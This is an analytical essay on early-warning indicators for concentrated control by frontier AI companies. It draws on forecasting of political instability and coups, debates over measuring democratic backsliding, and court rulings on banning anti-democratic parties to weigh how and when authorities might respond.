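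6. Weight and combine them.
7. Test how uncertainty and different choices change the result.
8. Go back to the data to see which indicators drive the result.
9. Compare the index with other indicators.
10. Present the results.

Their paper takes only the first step. The index remains a concept, and nobody appears to have published a running version by December 2026.

If the organisers replaced a frontier AI company's missing figure with the industry average, the company could improve its score by withholding a bad figure. It would be safer to leave the gap visible and treat a newly missing figure as a reason to ask questions.

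The design would also deliver less than its name suggests. Kim and colleagues warn that the dimensions may not be comparable and that a single number cannot capture an actor's total power. They would publish a profile of each actor, a set of figures for each pair and a written report, which is closer to a dashboard than a single score. The aim is not to eliminate every disparity, since governments, for example, ought to have more power than companies to make rules.

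One existing measurement shows how much a concentration index depends on what it counts. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) calculates concentration in the ties between AI companies from December 2022 to June 2026. For compute and hardware, it gives an HHI of 0.054 (540 on the usual 10,000-point scale), far below the figure for chip sales, which Nvidia dominates. A count of relationships is a poor measure of how much money or how many chips pass through each one. The paper's finding that concentration rose even as more companies joined the network is more useful.

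### How much one alarm is worth

Even an accurate indicator gives mostly false alarms when the danger is rare. Suppose that in any year 2% of the companies under watch are on the way to entrenched control, and that an indicator flags 80% of them and 10% of the rest. In 1,000 company-years (a company-year is one company watched for one year), there would be 20 real cases and 980 harmless ones. The indicator would flag 16 of the real cases and 98 of the harmless ones, so only 14% of its 114 alarms would be real.

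In general, if b is the yearly base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

chance that an alarm is real = b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

A second indicator helps a great deal if it is equally accurate and independent of the first. Both would raise an alarm in 64% of real cases (0.8 × 0.8) but in only 1% of harmless ones (0.1 × 0.1), so two alarms would mean a 57% chance of a real case.

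Indicators of concentrated control are unlikely to be fully independent, because they may share a source or respond to the same innocent event, such as a product launch. Suppose the second indicator repeats half of the first one's false alarms and 90% of its correct ones. The chance that control is really concentrating when both give an alarm then falls to 23%. If the two always agree, the chance stays at 14%, the same as with one indicator.

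All these figures are invented, and nobody knows the real base rate. The table shows how the results change if the rate is ten times lower or five times higher than assumed.

| Yearly base rate | One alarm | Two correlated alarms | Two independent alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2% | 3% | 11% |
| 2% | 14% | 23% | 57% |
| 10% | 47% | 62% | 88% |

Waiting for a second alarm has a price. With independent indicators, a monitor that acts only when both give an alarm would miss 36% of real cases, compared with 20% for one that acts on a single alarm. It therefore makes sense to ask for less certainty before a cheap step than before a drastic one. At a 14% chance, a step is worth taking if its benefit in a real case is more than about seven times its cost. A request for documents could easily pass that test. (The law may set its own standard of proof for anything stronger.)

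At these rates, a monitor of five developers should expect a false alarm about every two years and a real case about once a decade. Officials who had seen four or five false alarms might well ignore the next alarm. More frequent checks produce more false alarms unless the monitor adjusts for them. If the 10% false-alarm rate applies to each quarterly check, and the checks are independent, a harmless company has a 34% chance of setting off at least one alarm in a year.

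### Setting a level that leaves time to act

An alarm that comes when control is already entrenched is useless, however accurate it is. The level has to be low enough that the response takes effect before the danger point:

warning level = danger level − growth per year × years needed to act

Suppose a company would become dangerous at 50% of frontier compute and its share grows by 8 percentage points a year. If a response takes two and a half years, perhaps six months for the figure to become available, six months to investigate and 18 months for a remedy to work, the warning level is 50 − 8 × 2.5 = 30%. This example is also invented, and the dangerous share may differ between companies. A company whose board and customers can still refuse it may be less dangerous at 55% than a company without such checks at 35%.

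The formula assumes steady growth, which is often unrealistic. The next table uses the same danger level and response time but varies how the share grows.

| Growth | Points gained in two and a half years | Warning level |
|---|---|---|
| 8 points every year | 20 | 30% |
| The share doubles in two and a half years | 25 | 25% |
| 8 points a year, plus a sudden lease worth 5 points | 25 | 25% |
| 8 points in the first year, 12 in the second and 8 in the next six months | 28 | 22% |

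Both the doubling and the lease are plausible. In Epoch AI's simple projection, the joint share of OpenAI and Anthropic doubles in that time, and the Colossus 1 lease moved about 5% of the five leading developers' compute from one company to another.

The monitor should lower the warning level further to allow for measurement error. If estimates can be 5 percentage points too low, a company measured at 30% may really have 35%, so the level should drop by another 5 points.

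Past growth can be a poor guide to which row of the table applies. For example, the share of Anthropic's AI research led by Claude rose from under 1% to 26% in the six months to August 2026. If the share kept gaining the same number of points each month, it would reach 50% in about six more months. If it kept multiplying at the same rate, it would take about five weeks. If it followed an S-shaped curve, which starts slowly, speeds up and levels off near 100%, it would take a little under two months. An observer in August could not have known which path the share would follow, so the safest choice would have been to plan for the fastest.

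Growth in a share must eventually slow, because a share cannot exceed 100%. One expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* points to the share of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, held by its ten largest members, and describes it as "fairly conclusive". Those ten are now mainly AI companies, and by the expert's account their share had roughly quadrupled in five years, to 38%. Quadrupling again would take it to 152%. The expert allows that the rise may be a bubble.

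Sometimes no warning level leaves enough time to respond. If a company's share of compute grew by 20 points a year, a response that took two and a half years would have to begin when the company had no compute. The only solution then is to respond faster, for instance by giving an authority the power to demand records before any alarm. This probably applies to automated research already, because a share that gains 25 points in six months grows too fast for any two-year procedure.

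### The record of forecasting instability and coups

States have looked for early signs of civil wars, coups and failing democracies for decades, so their record is a useful test of early-warning indicators. According to USIP's *Using Quantitative and Qualitative Models to Forecast Instability* (2008), governments relied mostly on expert judgement after the Second World War and later turned to statistical models because experts had failed to predict major events.

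The best-known of these models comes from the Political Instability Task Force, which the US Central Intelligence Agency funds. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) identified 141 episodes of instability between 1955 and 2003, including civil wars and shifts from democracy to authoritarian rule. An episode began in only 1.9% of country-years. The study compared 117 of these episodes with 351 stable countries from the same regions and years, using data from two years before each episode.

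Of the many variables tested, four were enough to predict instability: regime type, infant mortality, armed conflict in at least four neighbouring states, and state discrimination against a minority. Regime type mattered most. The odds of instability were more than 30 times higher in partial democracies with bitterly divided factions than in full autocracies. Ethnic diversity, inflation, inequality and oil exports added nothing significant to the model.

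The model correctly classified just over 80% of both unstable and stable cases. But one in four cases in that sample was unstable, far more than in the real world. Goldstone and colleagues therefore ran a more realistic test, forecasting instability in every eligible country from 1995 to 2004 using only data from before each forecast year. They counted a ranking in the riskiest fifth of countries as a warning.

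| | Instability began | Country stayed stable |
|---|---|---|
| Model gave a warning | 18 | 233 |
| Model gave no warning | 3 | 992 |

The model predicted 18 of the 21 episodes of instability, or 86%, which is impressive two years ahead. But because such episodes are rare, only 18 of its 251 warnings, or 7%, were followed by instability at the predicted time. A country with a warning was about four times as likely as the average country to become unstable, but it would still most likely stay stable.

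Some of the false alarms were merely early. When a country entered the riskiest tenth, Goldstone and colleagues estimated that it had almost an even chance of instability within five years and nearly a 70% chance within ten. The model identified fragile countries well but was much worse at predicting when they would become unstable. Its accuracy was still 75% with data from four years before the event.

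Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019) retested the model in *The Future is a Moving Target* and found that its accuracy peaked in 1995–2004, the period Goldstone and colleagues had used for their test, and that it performed relatively poorly in later years. The Arab uprisings, which shook autocracies the model had classified as stable, explained only part of the decline. Bowlsby and colleagues concluded that the causes of instability change over time.

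Coup forecasting gives similar lessons. *Can We Predict Which Countries Are Most at Risk of a Coup?*, by students at the London School of Economics, describes models built on data from 150 countries between 1980 and 2024. The military's influence in government was by far the strongest predictor, and a coup in the past five years raised the estimated risk by about 10 percentage points. Unexpectedly, stronger judicial constraints on the executive were associated with a higher risk of a coup. The students suggest that rulers may have captured the courts and used them as weapons. Similarly, an AI company's board could have extensive formal powers and still be a tool of the executive it is supposed to restrain.

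The coup models missed the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021 and the storming of Brazil's government buildings in January 2023. The students explain that models based on structural conditions can't detect crises that grow out of political rhetoric and eroding norms. This explanation is reasonable, but it means a country can look safe on every indicator until someone tries an unfamiliar method.

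Changes can give a warning that levels miss. The students compare each country's risk with its own past:

z-score = (current risk − the country's average risk) / the usual variation in its risk

In 2024 Haiti's estimated risk was about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is not especially high. But its z-score was 1.57, meaning the risk was well above Haiti's own norm, and the students record a coup weeks later. This is weak evidence because it is a single success chosen after the event. Still, a monitor could easily compare each AI company with its own norm in the same way, since a sudden change in a modest share may matter more than a large share that has been stable for years.

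### Expert judgement and facts anyone can count

Some aspects of control are easy to count, such as chips, while others require judgement, such as whether a director is really independent. People who measure democracy also have to choose between counting and judgement. Democratic Erosion (2025), an academic consortium, explains in its guide to measuring backsliding that expert ratings are more open to bias, while objective measures can miss aspects of erosion that are hard to quantify. A log of events shows how erosion and resistance unfold, but is hard to turn into a score for comparing countries.

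Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based at the University of Gothenburg, relies heavily on expert ratings. It has about 4,200 country experts, according to *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2025). Usually five to ten of them answer each question, such as how free and fair an election was, on a scale from 0 to 4. V-Dem then uses a statistical model to correct for some experts being stricter than others.

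V-Dem's scores show a modest global decline in democracy during the past decade. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng (2024) looked for the same decline in facts that qualified observers would agree on, and found little sign of it. Ruling parties had lost elections at a fairly constant rate since the late 1990s. Between 2000 and 2018, leaders who reached a term limit tried to evade it in 60 of 234 cases, with no clear trend. The evidence on press freedom was mixed, as governments jailed more journalists but fewer were murdered.

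Little and Meng offer two explanations for the gap. Experts may have become more pessimistic because the media report more backsliding. V-Dem's correction would not remove such a shift, because it assumes each expert's standards stay the same over time. Alternatively, leaders may have adopted subtler methods that objective measures miss. Little and Meng think expert bias explains at least part of the gap.

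Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues from the V-Dem project replied in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024) that any measure has to balance how much of democracy it covers against the potential for bias. Facts that everyone can agree on may leave out much of what matters. Gorokhovskaia (2024), in *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure*, defends Freedom House, a US organisation that also uses expert ratings, against the suggestion that experts in the United States are caught in an alarmed media bubble. She notes that most of Freedom House's analysts live outside the country.

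*Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (2024) reaches a middle position. It used observable facts to predict three established democracy indices and found stagnation or, at most, a modest decline overall. The backsliding it did find began later and was weaker than some of the original indices suggested. Little and Meng (2024), responding to critics in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, stress that everyone in the debate agrees democracy is eroding in at least some countries.

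A particular country can therefore have a serious problem however the dispute over the global average is resolved. That dispute matters less for AI, where a monitor cares about the most dangerous company, not the average. But the possible bias in expert ratings matters a lot. Concern about AI companies grew sharply in 2026, and experts who read alarming headlines every week might rate the same boardroom arrangement more harshly than they would have a year earlier.

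The monitor could ask the experts to rate the same fictional company every year. If its score rises, their standards have changed, and the monitor can adjust the other scores. This would not help with companies that have become better at hiding their control. When expert ratings rise but the countable indicators stay flat, the monitor should ask the experts which specific events led to their ratings and check those.

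### Few companies and no past cases

Goldstone and colleagues had 117 usable episodes to learn which signs mattered. Anyone monitoring frontier AI has about five companies and no example of entrenched control, so they can't calculate the weights for an index or test whether an indicator detects real cases. Waiting for more data would help only slowly, because even if five companies went ten years without a case, the true rate could still be almost 6% per company per year.

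False alarms are easier to study because rules can be tested against past cases that proved harmless. A rule that gave a warning whenever one developer led for a year would have flagged OpenAI in early 2024, just as a rival overtook GPT-4. A rule based on OpenAI's share of business spending in 2023 would also have given a false alarm. Both failures are reasons to require a second indicator, though neither shows that the rule would miss a real case.

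The absence of past cases makes forecasters more useful. Parus Analytics, a forecasting consultancy, reports that superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, are about as accurate as the Task Force's models. A monitor could ask them questions that will be settled soon, such as whether any developer will rent another's largest data centre within a year, and use the results to learn whose judgement to trust on AI companies. However, forecasters who do well on short-term questions may not be as good at predicting entrenchment.

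In Goldstone and colleagues' model of political instability in states, how a country chose its leaders and managed political competition mattered far more than its economic resources. If companies are similar, who can overrule the chief executive may be a better warning sign than the number of chips. This is only an analogy, since a company can buy power in ways that a government can't. But it is a good reason not to let compute outweigh the other indicators merely because it is easy to measure.

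None of these accuracy figures applies to AI companies, which are fewer and less independent of one another than countries. They rent from one another and depend on the same chip maker, so one event can change every reading at once. If a model built on half a century of data lost accuracy within a few years, warning levels set for AI companies in 2026 will need regular revision.

### Gaming a published level

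Published measurements change what companies do, which is often the intention. *Next-Billion AI Index* (2026) credits the Foundation Model Transparency Index with making transparency something companies could compete on, and Kim and colleagues note that developers became more open on average. Scores fell in 2025, however, so the effect may not have lasted.

If a warning level is published, a company also knows how much it can accumulate without attracting attention. If the level is 30%, it might stop at 29% and place its next data centre with a partner that follows its instructions. If the monitor counted chips only at the end of each quarter, the company could lease some out for the last week. It could also relabel internal inference as training, or replace a veto with a duty to consult that looks much the same on paper.

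If a company gives up compute to stay below the 30% level, and someone else now decides what runs on those chips, the company has become less dominant and the level has worked. But Little and Meng suggest that leaders may have moved to subtler methods, and companies could do the same. If companies keep all their published indicators low while evaluators and employees report growing control, the indicators have probably stopped working.

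Readings just below a warning level can be a clue that companies are gaming the indicator. If the level is 30%, one report of 29% means little, but three companies that each report between 28% and 30% for several quarters deserve a closer look. A monitor can make gaming harder by averaging readings over the whole quarter, checking on random dates and combining records from different sources.

Keeping the levels secret would prevent companies from aiming just below them, but officials could then lower a level for a company they disliked, or raise it for a friend, and nobody could prove it. As a compromise, the monitor could publish which indicators count, write the exact levels in a sealed document and publish only the document's digital fingerprint. When the monitor later revealed the document, anyone could use the fingerprint to check that the levels had not been changed after the readings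 came in. The monitor would need to reveal each set of levels after a year or so and choose a new one.

Companies may also try to influence the choice of indicators. Kim and colleagues want technology companies represented in their Delphi process, which would bring in knowledge that outsiders lack. But the anonymity that protects a campaigner from an executive would also hide which participants argued for a weaker indicator. The organisers could publish how each group answered, without naming individuals, so that readers could see whether the companies preferred the measures easiest for them to meet.

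If an alarm brings a long investigation, the leader's competitors can also gain by supplying tips that push its reading over the warning level. The monitor should still accept these tips, since competitors often know a great deal, but it shouldn't count one as the second independent alarm until someone without a stake in the result has confirmed it.

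## How democracies decide when to act against an early threat

A person or group identified by an early warning may not have done anything wrong yet, so a democracy has to decide whether anyone may act on the warning. Democracies have faced this problem since at least the 1930s, when parties that meant to abolish free elections competed in them. A state that wants to stop such a party early may have to prove the party's aim, its capacity to succeed and the imminence of the danger. Courts and scholars disagree about how much of each to require.

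### Loewenstein's case for militant democracy

The classic argument for militant democracy is Karl Loewenstein's *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, I* (1937). Loewenstein, a legal scholar who had left Germany after Hitler took power, argued that fascism was a technique for gaining power, not an ideology, and that it depended on the freedoms it meant to destroy. A fascist party would run in elections, use its rights of speech and assembly, and build a private army that it described as meeting stewards. It would stay within the law until the state could no longer resist, so a government that waited for an open crime would act too late.

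Loewenstein's main example was Germany's Weimar Republic. In 1922, after the murder of the foreign minister, Walther Rathenau, parliament passed a law to protect the republic, but Bavaria defied it and hostile courts weakened it. After the election of September 1930, any constitutional amendment needed the votes of the parties it would have restrained, so by his account the republic lost its strongest legal remedy more than two years before it fell. The national government banned political uniforms in the spring of 1932, then lifted the ban within two months. Hitler became chancellor in January 1933.

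Loewenstein (1937), in *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, II*, surveyed the defensive laws of eleven European democracies, which ranged from bans on whole parties to bans on uniforms and private armies. He concluded that success depended on how early a country passed such laws, how well it drafted them and, above all, how firmly officials enforced them. In 1930, for example, Finland outlawed parties that sought to change the political order by force. It did so mainly to suppress the Communists, under pressure from the semi-fascist Lapua movement. When the Lapuans attempted an armed rising in 1932, the government used the same powers against them, and the rising collapsed.

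Loewenstein's survey is weak evidence that the laws worked, because by his own account fascist movements in Sweden, Norway and Denmark were negligible anyway. He also thought governments could suspend fundamental rights to preserve them, and he called for a "disciplined" or even "authoritarian" democracy.

### Two rival models

Malkopoulou and Norman's *Three Models of Democratic Self-Defence* (2018) objects that militant democracy is elitist, because it lets a few people exclude others from politics. The procedural model avoids this by keeping political competition open, but Malkopoulou and Norman think it ignores social and political realities. They prefer a social model, which also keeps competition open and tries to reduce the deprivation and exclusion that feed extremism.

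The models differ in when a democracy acts. A militant democracy can act once a group shows what it intends, while a procedural one usually waits until somebody breaks the rules. Social policy can start before any dangerous group exists, without accusing anyone, but it works too slowly to be much help against a leader who has already begun to dismiss judges.

Malkopoulou's *Three Models of Democratic Self-Defence: The Greek Case* examines how Greece responded to Golden Dawn, a violent far-right party. Greece's constitution does not provide for banning parties, and the state relied on ordinary criminal law. Police arrested Golden Dawn's leaders in September 2013, after a supporter murdered the musician Pavlos Fyssas, and seven years later a court convicted them of running a criminal organisation. Relying on criminal law meant that prosecutors did not have to argue that the party's ideas were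 dangerous, but also that the main case against it began only after a killing.

### What courts have required

Germany's constitution lets the Federal Constitutional Court ban a party that seeks to undermine or abolish the free democratic order. According to *12 Thesen zum NPD-Urteil*, the court has received five applications and granted two, against the neo-Nazi Socialist Reich Party in 1952 and the Communist Party in 1956. The Communists had won only 2.2% of the vote in 1953, but the court held that a party could be unconstitutional even if it had no prospect of achieving its aims in the foreseeable future.

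The court abandoned that rule in 2017, when it refused to ban the far-right National Democratic Party (NPD). The Federal Constitutional Court's *No prohibition of the National Democratic Party of Germany* (2017) explains that the party was working systematically to replace the constitutional order with an authoritarian state for ethnic Germans. But the party had fewer than 6,000 members, and no party in the national or state parliaments would form a coalition with it. The judges unanimously decided that it had no realistic chance of success.

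Under the new test, the state must show "specific and weighty indications" that a party could succeed, but it need not show a specific danger. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 17 January 2017* adds that success outside elections also counts. A party's use of force would be strong evidence, as would an "atmosphere of fear" that kept people in one region out of politics.

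The court also restricts how the state may gather its evidence. An earlier case against the NPD collapsed in 2003 because the state had informants among the party's leaders. The 2017 judgment requires the state to withdraw such informants, since they might help write the statements that the state uses against the party.

The European Court of Human Rights ruled on the ban of a much stronger party. Refah, an Islamist party, had led Turkey's government from 1996 to 1997, and Turkey's Constitutional Court dissolved it in January 1998. According to Quimbee's *Refah Partisi (The Welfare Party) v. Turkey*, Refah held more seats in parliament than any other party, and a 1997 poll projected it might win 67% of the vote at the next general election. The European Court first upheld the ban in 2001 by four votes to three. The three dissenters considered the ban disproportionate, according to ICNL's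 *Refah Partisi (The Welfare Party) and Others v. Turkey*. All 17 judges of the court's Grand Chamber upheld the ban in 2003.

In *Refah Partisi (The Welfare Party) and Others v. Turkey* (2003), the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights asked whether there was plausible evidence of a sufficiently imminent risk to democracy, whether the leaders' acts and speeches were attributable to the party, and whether together they gave a clear picture of an undemocratic programme. Law and Pluralism's *Refah Partisi and Others v. Turkey* records the principle that a state need not wait to intervene, so Turkey did not have to let Refah gain full power and begin to carry out its plans.

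| Ruling | Aim | Capacity | Imminence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communist Party, 1956 | Hostile aims that the party actively pursues | Not required | Not required | Ban |
| Refah, 2003 | A clear undemocratic programme, judged from acts and speeches together | A real chance of governing without coalition partners | A sufficiently imminent risk, even if the party has not begun to carry out its plans | Ban upheld |
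| NPD, 2017 | Hostile aims and systematic work towards them | Strong signs that success is at least possible | No specific danger required | No ban |

The German court considers its current test fully compatible with Strasbourg's, but as written it requires less, because the danger need not be imminent. Both tests avoid the main fault of the 1956 rule, which allowed the state to ban a party that threatened nobody. But a party strong enough to ban under either test may have millions of voters, who will regard the ban as an attack on themselves.

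Proceedings can also use up much of the time that an early test gains. The Communist case took almost five years and the second NPD case more than three. A fast-growing party could go from having no realistic chance to governing while the judges were still hearing evidence.

### Warning signs in what leaders say and do

Courts examine a party after somebody has accused it, but political scientists have looked for signs that voters and other parties could recognise sooner. In *The Breakdown of Democratic Regimes* (1978), Juan Linz described disloyal politicians as those who appeal to the army for help, deny that their rivals have a right to govern, or won't renounce violence. He was also concerned about semi-loyal politicians, who may obey the law themselves but excuse or protect allies who break it.

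Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt built on Linz's work in *How Democracies Die* (2018). They list four signs of an authoritarian politician:

1. Rejecting the democratic rules of the game, or showing only weak commitment to them.
2. Denying that opponents are legitimate, for example by calling them criminals or foreign agents.
3. Tolerating or encouraging violence.
4. Showing a readiness to restrict the civil liberties of opponents or the media.

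Levitsky and Ziblatt regard even one of these as a reason for concern. They judge that Donald Trump showed all four before he took office in 2017, and that Richard Nixon was the only other major-party presidential candidate in a century to show any. The list is useful because anyone can apply it before a politician has power. However, observers with different politics may disagree about whether a particular remark counts, and a careful politician can avoid such remarks.

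### When every step looks lawful

Bermeo (2016) argues in *On Democratic Backsliding* that the threat to democracy has changed since the Cold War. Open-ended coups and blatant election-day fraud have declined. Subtler ways of tilting elections, such as harassing opponents long before the vote, have become more common. So has executive aggrandizement, in which elected leaders weaken the checks on their power one at a time. Parliaments, courts or referendums often approve these changes, which makes them look legitimate.

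In Hungary, for example, the governing party won two-thirds of the seats in parliament in 2010. It then adopted a new constitution, enlarged the constitutional court from 11 judges to 15 and lowered the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62. Each step had precedents in other democracies. The European Union's highest court found the retirement rule unlawful in November 2012, but the government had already replaced many of the judges, and most of those replaced did not return to their old posts.

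Judging each step separately can hide a pattern. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a new government wants to entrench itself, and that such a government is twice as likely as an ordinary one to take each of six steps. The chance that the new government wants to entrench itself rises to about 10% after one step and 77% after all six. An official who starts again from 5% at every step never gets above 10%. This calculation treats the steps as independent, so it exaggerates the danger if one innocent plan, such as a promised reform of the courts, explains several of them.

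Gradual change also makes resistance harder to organise. Haggard (2021), in *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding*, finds across 16 cases that small steps divide and disorient the opposition. Some people want to fight the first step, while others wait for a worse one. Polarisation and the ruler's control of the legislature add to the problem.

Party bans offer little protection against a ruling party, because a court is unlikely to ban the party that appoints its judges. In *Democratic Erosion and Militant Democracy*, Ginsburg and Huq (2018) therefore want constitutional lawyers to study defences against "death by a thousand cuts", and warn that older techniques may no longer work.

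### Does acting early work?

The best statistical evidence distinguishes democracies that never begin to decline from those that decline but survive. *How democracies prevail* (Boese-Schlosser, Edgell and colleagues, 2021) used data on regime changes since 1900 and found that democracies were generally good at avoiding decline, though much less so after the Cold War. According to the summary of the study by Boese, Edgell and Hellmeier, only one in five democracies avoided breakdown once decline had begun. An earlier version, *Deterring Dictatorship* (Boese, Edgell and colleagues, 2020), counted 36 democracies that had broken down in this way since the early 1990s.

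These figures favour early action, but the 20% chance of survival doesn't apply to a democracy that has just passed its first bad law. A decline enters the data only once a country's electoral democracy score has fallen by at least 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a country that stopped the slide sooner counts as one that never declined. Countries have also recovered from far worse positions. Youngs notes that a small number that were becoming autocratic have dramatically reversed course.

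Richer democracies were less likely to start declining. Once decline had begun, wealth gave no clear protection, but strong judicial constraints on the executive and a long history of democratic institutions were associated with survival. This suggests protecting the courts first, although the data can't show whether strong courts help democracies survive or merely last longer in democracies that were already safer.

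*What halts democratic erosion?* (Laebens and Lührmann, 2021) identifies three cases in which erosion stopped in time: Benin (2007–2012), Ecuador (2008–2010) and South Korea (2008–2016). In South Korea, mass protests over a corruption scandal led parliament to impeach President Park Geun-hye in December 2016, and the Constitutional Court removed her three months later. In Ecuador, President Rafael Correa did not run again in 2017. His successor broke with him, and voters restored term limits in a 2018 referendum.

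In Benin, President Thomas Boni Yayi left office in 2016 at the end of his second term, as the constitution required. But the recovery did not last, and under his successor no opposition party could run in the 2019 parliamentary election. The three cases were also chosen because erosion stopped, so they cannot be used to estimate how often the same pressure fails.

How an opposition resists can matter as much as when it starts. Gamboa (2022) argues in *Opposition Strategies against the Erosion of Democracy* that slow erosion gives opponents time to respond even after a hostile leader has taken office, so their methods and goals affect the outcome. Her main comparison, according to a review by Global Americans, is between Colombia under Álvaro Uribe and Venezuela under Hugo Chávez. Both presidents attacked the press, concentrated power and tried to extend their time in office by changing the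 constitution.

Chávez's opponents supported a coup in April 2002 that removed him for two days, then a long strike at the state oil company. He used both to justify purging the army and the company. In 2005 the main opposition parties boycotted the parliamentary election, which left his allies with nearly every seat. In Colombia, Uribe's opponents worked through Congress and the courts instead. In February 2010 the Constitutional Court blocked a referendum that would have let him seek a third term, and he left office that August.

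In *How Oppositions Fight Back*, Gamboa concludes that moderate methods within institutions are safer because they preserve the opposition's legitimacy. She adds that these methods need strong support for democracy at home and abroad, which was missing in El Salvador under Nayib Bukele. In May 2021, a new legislature controlled by his allies dismissed all five judges of the constitutional chamber on its first day, leaving opponents who planned to rely on that court no time to use it.

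Moderation alone may not be enough against a regime that is already highly authoritarian. In the University of Notre Dame's *Lessons from Venezuela's democratic collapse*, Gamboa says that even winning an election doesn't guarantee a transition, and that combining institutional methods with others would probably be more powerful.

Democracies that survive attacks by their own leaders may do so partly because those leaders make mistakes. *Democracy in Trouble* pairs democracies that survived such attacks with similar ones that did not. In the survivors, leaders lost their positions through policy blunders and miscalculations. An opposition cannot count on such mistakes, but it can make sure that elections and courts still work when leaders make them.

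### Principles for early intervention

These rulings and cases suggest four principles. They are a synthesis, since no court or study has tested them together.

1. Act while the checks still work. The deadline is the point at which a leader can block the remedy, as in Germany in 1930, which may come years before democracy ends. A threat to the court that would hear the case is therefore more urgent than an equally serious threat elsewhere.
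2. Judge the steps as a series. The Strasbourg court assessed Refah's speeches and acts together, and a reviewer can ask in the same way what a set of reforms allows a leader to do. The leader should have a chance to explain the whole set.
3. Prefer measures that someone can later reverse. The Bundestag's *Das NPD-Urteil des Bundesverfassungsgerichts vom 17. Januar 2017* notes that the German court left it to legislators to create sanctions short of a ban. They amended the constitution that year so that the court could withdraw a hostile party's public funding, even if the party had no chance of success. In January 2024 the court withdrew the NPD's for six years, by which time the party had renamed itself Die Heimat.
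4. Keep the measure in proportion to the evidence, and let an independent body review it. Strasbourg requires a "pressing social need" for a ban. The German court applies no separate test of proportionality, because a party that meets the strict criteria must be dissolved. A choice of milder sanctions is therefore especially valuable there.

The principles can conflict. Review takes time, and the evidence of intent is usually weakest when the checks are strongest. A reversible measure helps with both problems, because a mistake does less harm and the authorities can strengthen or lift the measure as they learn more.

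### The danger of abuse

The most serious objection to early defence is that a government can use it against legitimate opponents. Loewenstein's own examples support this. Austria's chancellor, Engelbert Dollfuss, outlawed subversive movements of all kinds in May 1933. Nine months later he crushed the Socialists, who were loyal to the constitution, and set up a one-party state.

Established democracies have abused preventive powers too. e-flux's *Trump and the History of "Militant Democracy" in the US* summarises an essay in which Udi Greenberg argues that the doctrine of militant democracy influenced the US government during the Second World War, when it held Japanese Americans and thousands of Latin American citizens in preventive detention. Croce (2024), in *Democracy constrained or militant*, argues more broadly that militant democracy is a form of conservatism and can harm the democracy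 it is supposed to protect.

Modern defenders reply that the state should protect much less. The Loop's *Democratising militant democracy?* describes recent theories that protect only an essential core of democracy and leave everything else open to political dispute. Bastiaan Rijpkema defines that core as self-correction, citizens' ability to revoke any earlier decision. On this view, a party may campaign for almost any policy, but it may not remove the elections, rival parties or free speech that people would need to reverse it. The German court similarly protects human dignity, democracy and the rule of law, but allows parties to campaign to restore the monarchy or abolish the federal states.

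A narrow core makes abuse harder to disguise, but somebody still has to decide who threatens it, and Turkey shows how hard that can be. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, a former Refah mayor of Istanbul, helped found a new party, the AKP, which won the 2002 election. In 2008 six of the Constitutional Court's eleven judges voted to close the party, one fewer than required, and the court cut its public funding instead. Many people saw the case as judges trying to overturn an election. But the judges' fears had some basis, because Erdoğan's government later weakened the courts and the press despite the ban on Refah and the cut to the AKP's funding.

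Who holds defensive powers may therefore matter more than how those powers are worded. If the threat comes from the government, giving the executive emergency powers makes the threat worse. It is safer to give them to bodies whose members the executive can't appoint or dismiss alone, and to let the powers expire unless parliament renews them. Loewenstein praised Estonia's president, Konstantin Päts, for using emergency powers to stop a fascist coup in 1934. He expected the suspension of constitutional government to be temporary, but political parties were still illegal when Soviet troops occupied the country in 1940.

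## Choosing an early response to a warning about an AI company

The principles for defending a democracy early assume that somebody wants to abolish it, but a company that exceeds a warning level may have no such aim. It may have bought its chips lawfully, hired well and built a better model than anyone else. Officials still have to decide how to respond, and most of their options are much milder than banning a political party.

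### How far a company resembles a party

When courts decide whether to ban a political party, they now look for both hostile aims and some capacity to achieve them. Germany's NPD escaped a ban because it had hostile aims but lacked the capacity to achieve them. A warning about an AI company usually shows growing capacity but no evidence of hostile aims, so it could not meet those tests either.

Capacity alone can still justify milder measures. Since the 2008 financial crisis, regulators have made the largest banks hold extra capital, even if they are not suspected of wrongdoing, because the failure of such a bank would damage the whole economy. A company also has a weaker claim than a political party to be left alone, since requesting its records, unlike banning a party, does not take a choice away from voters. It seems reasonable to let capacity justify measures that inform the authorities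 or preserve alternatives. Taking away something a company has built should require more, such as harmful conduct or the failure of milder measures.

This comparison is an inference. The party-ban rulings concern politics, and applying the four principles of early defence to companies goes further than Forethought's recommendations of divided authority and legislative oversight for AI projects.

**Acting while the checks still work.** This principle applies well to AI companies. In a fictional scenario by 80,000 Hours, a US president proposes to block a merger that would put 60% of the country's AI compute under one company. The proposal fails after a government council's economic models predict collapse. The council's AI systems all run on technology from one of the merging companies. A company can't dismiss judges as a ruling party can, so the government keeps its legal powers for longer.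 But even without a vote to give them up, it may lose the practical ability to use them.

**Judging the steps as a series.** An exclusive lease, a withheld model and a lost veto may be a stronger warning together than separately, but a successful company's history can look much the same. Lasting advantages that protect a company from rivals, which the OECD calls moats, can come from innovation as well as from exclusive access to an input. A reviewer could ask whether each step would have made sense if it did nothing to weaken rivals or overseers. Building a data centre to serve customers would pass this test, but leasing chips and leaving them idle would not. Competition lawyers use a similar test for conduct that excludes rivals.

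**Preferring reversible measures.** Whether a measure can be reversed depends more on its details than on how harsh it sounds. For example, a government can restore a party's funding after cutting it, but publishing a model's weights cannot be undone.

An early response should be proportionate and independently reviewed. Companies can appeal to courts, as Anthropic did. But a government may also be the company's customer or want control of its models, so the department that buys from a company should not decide whether that company is dangerous.

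### Competition law that already acts early

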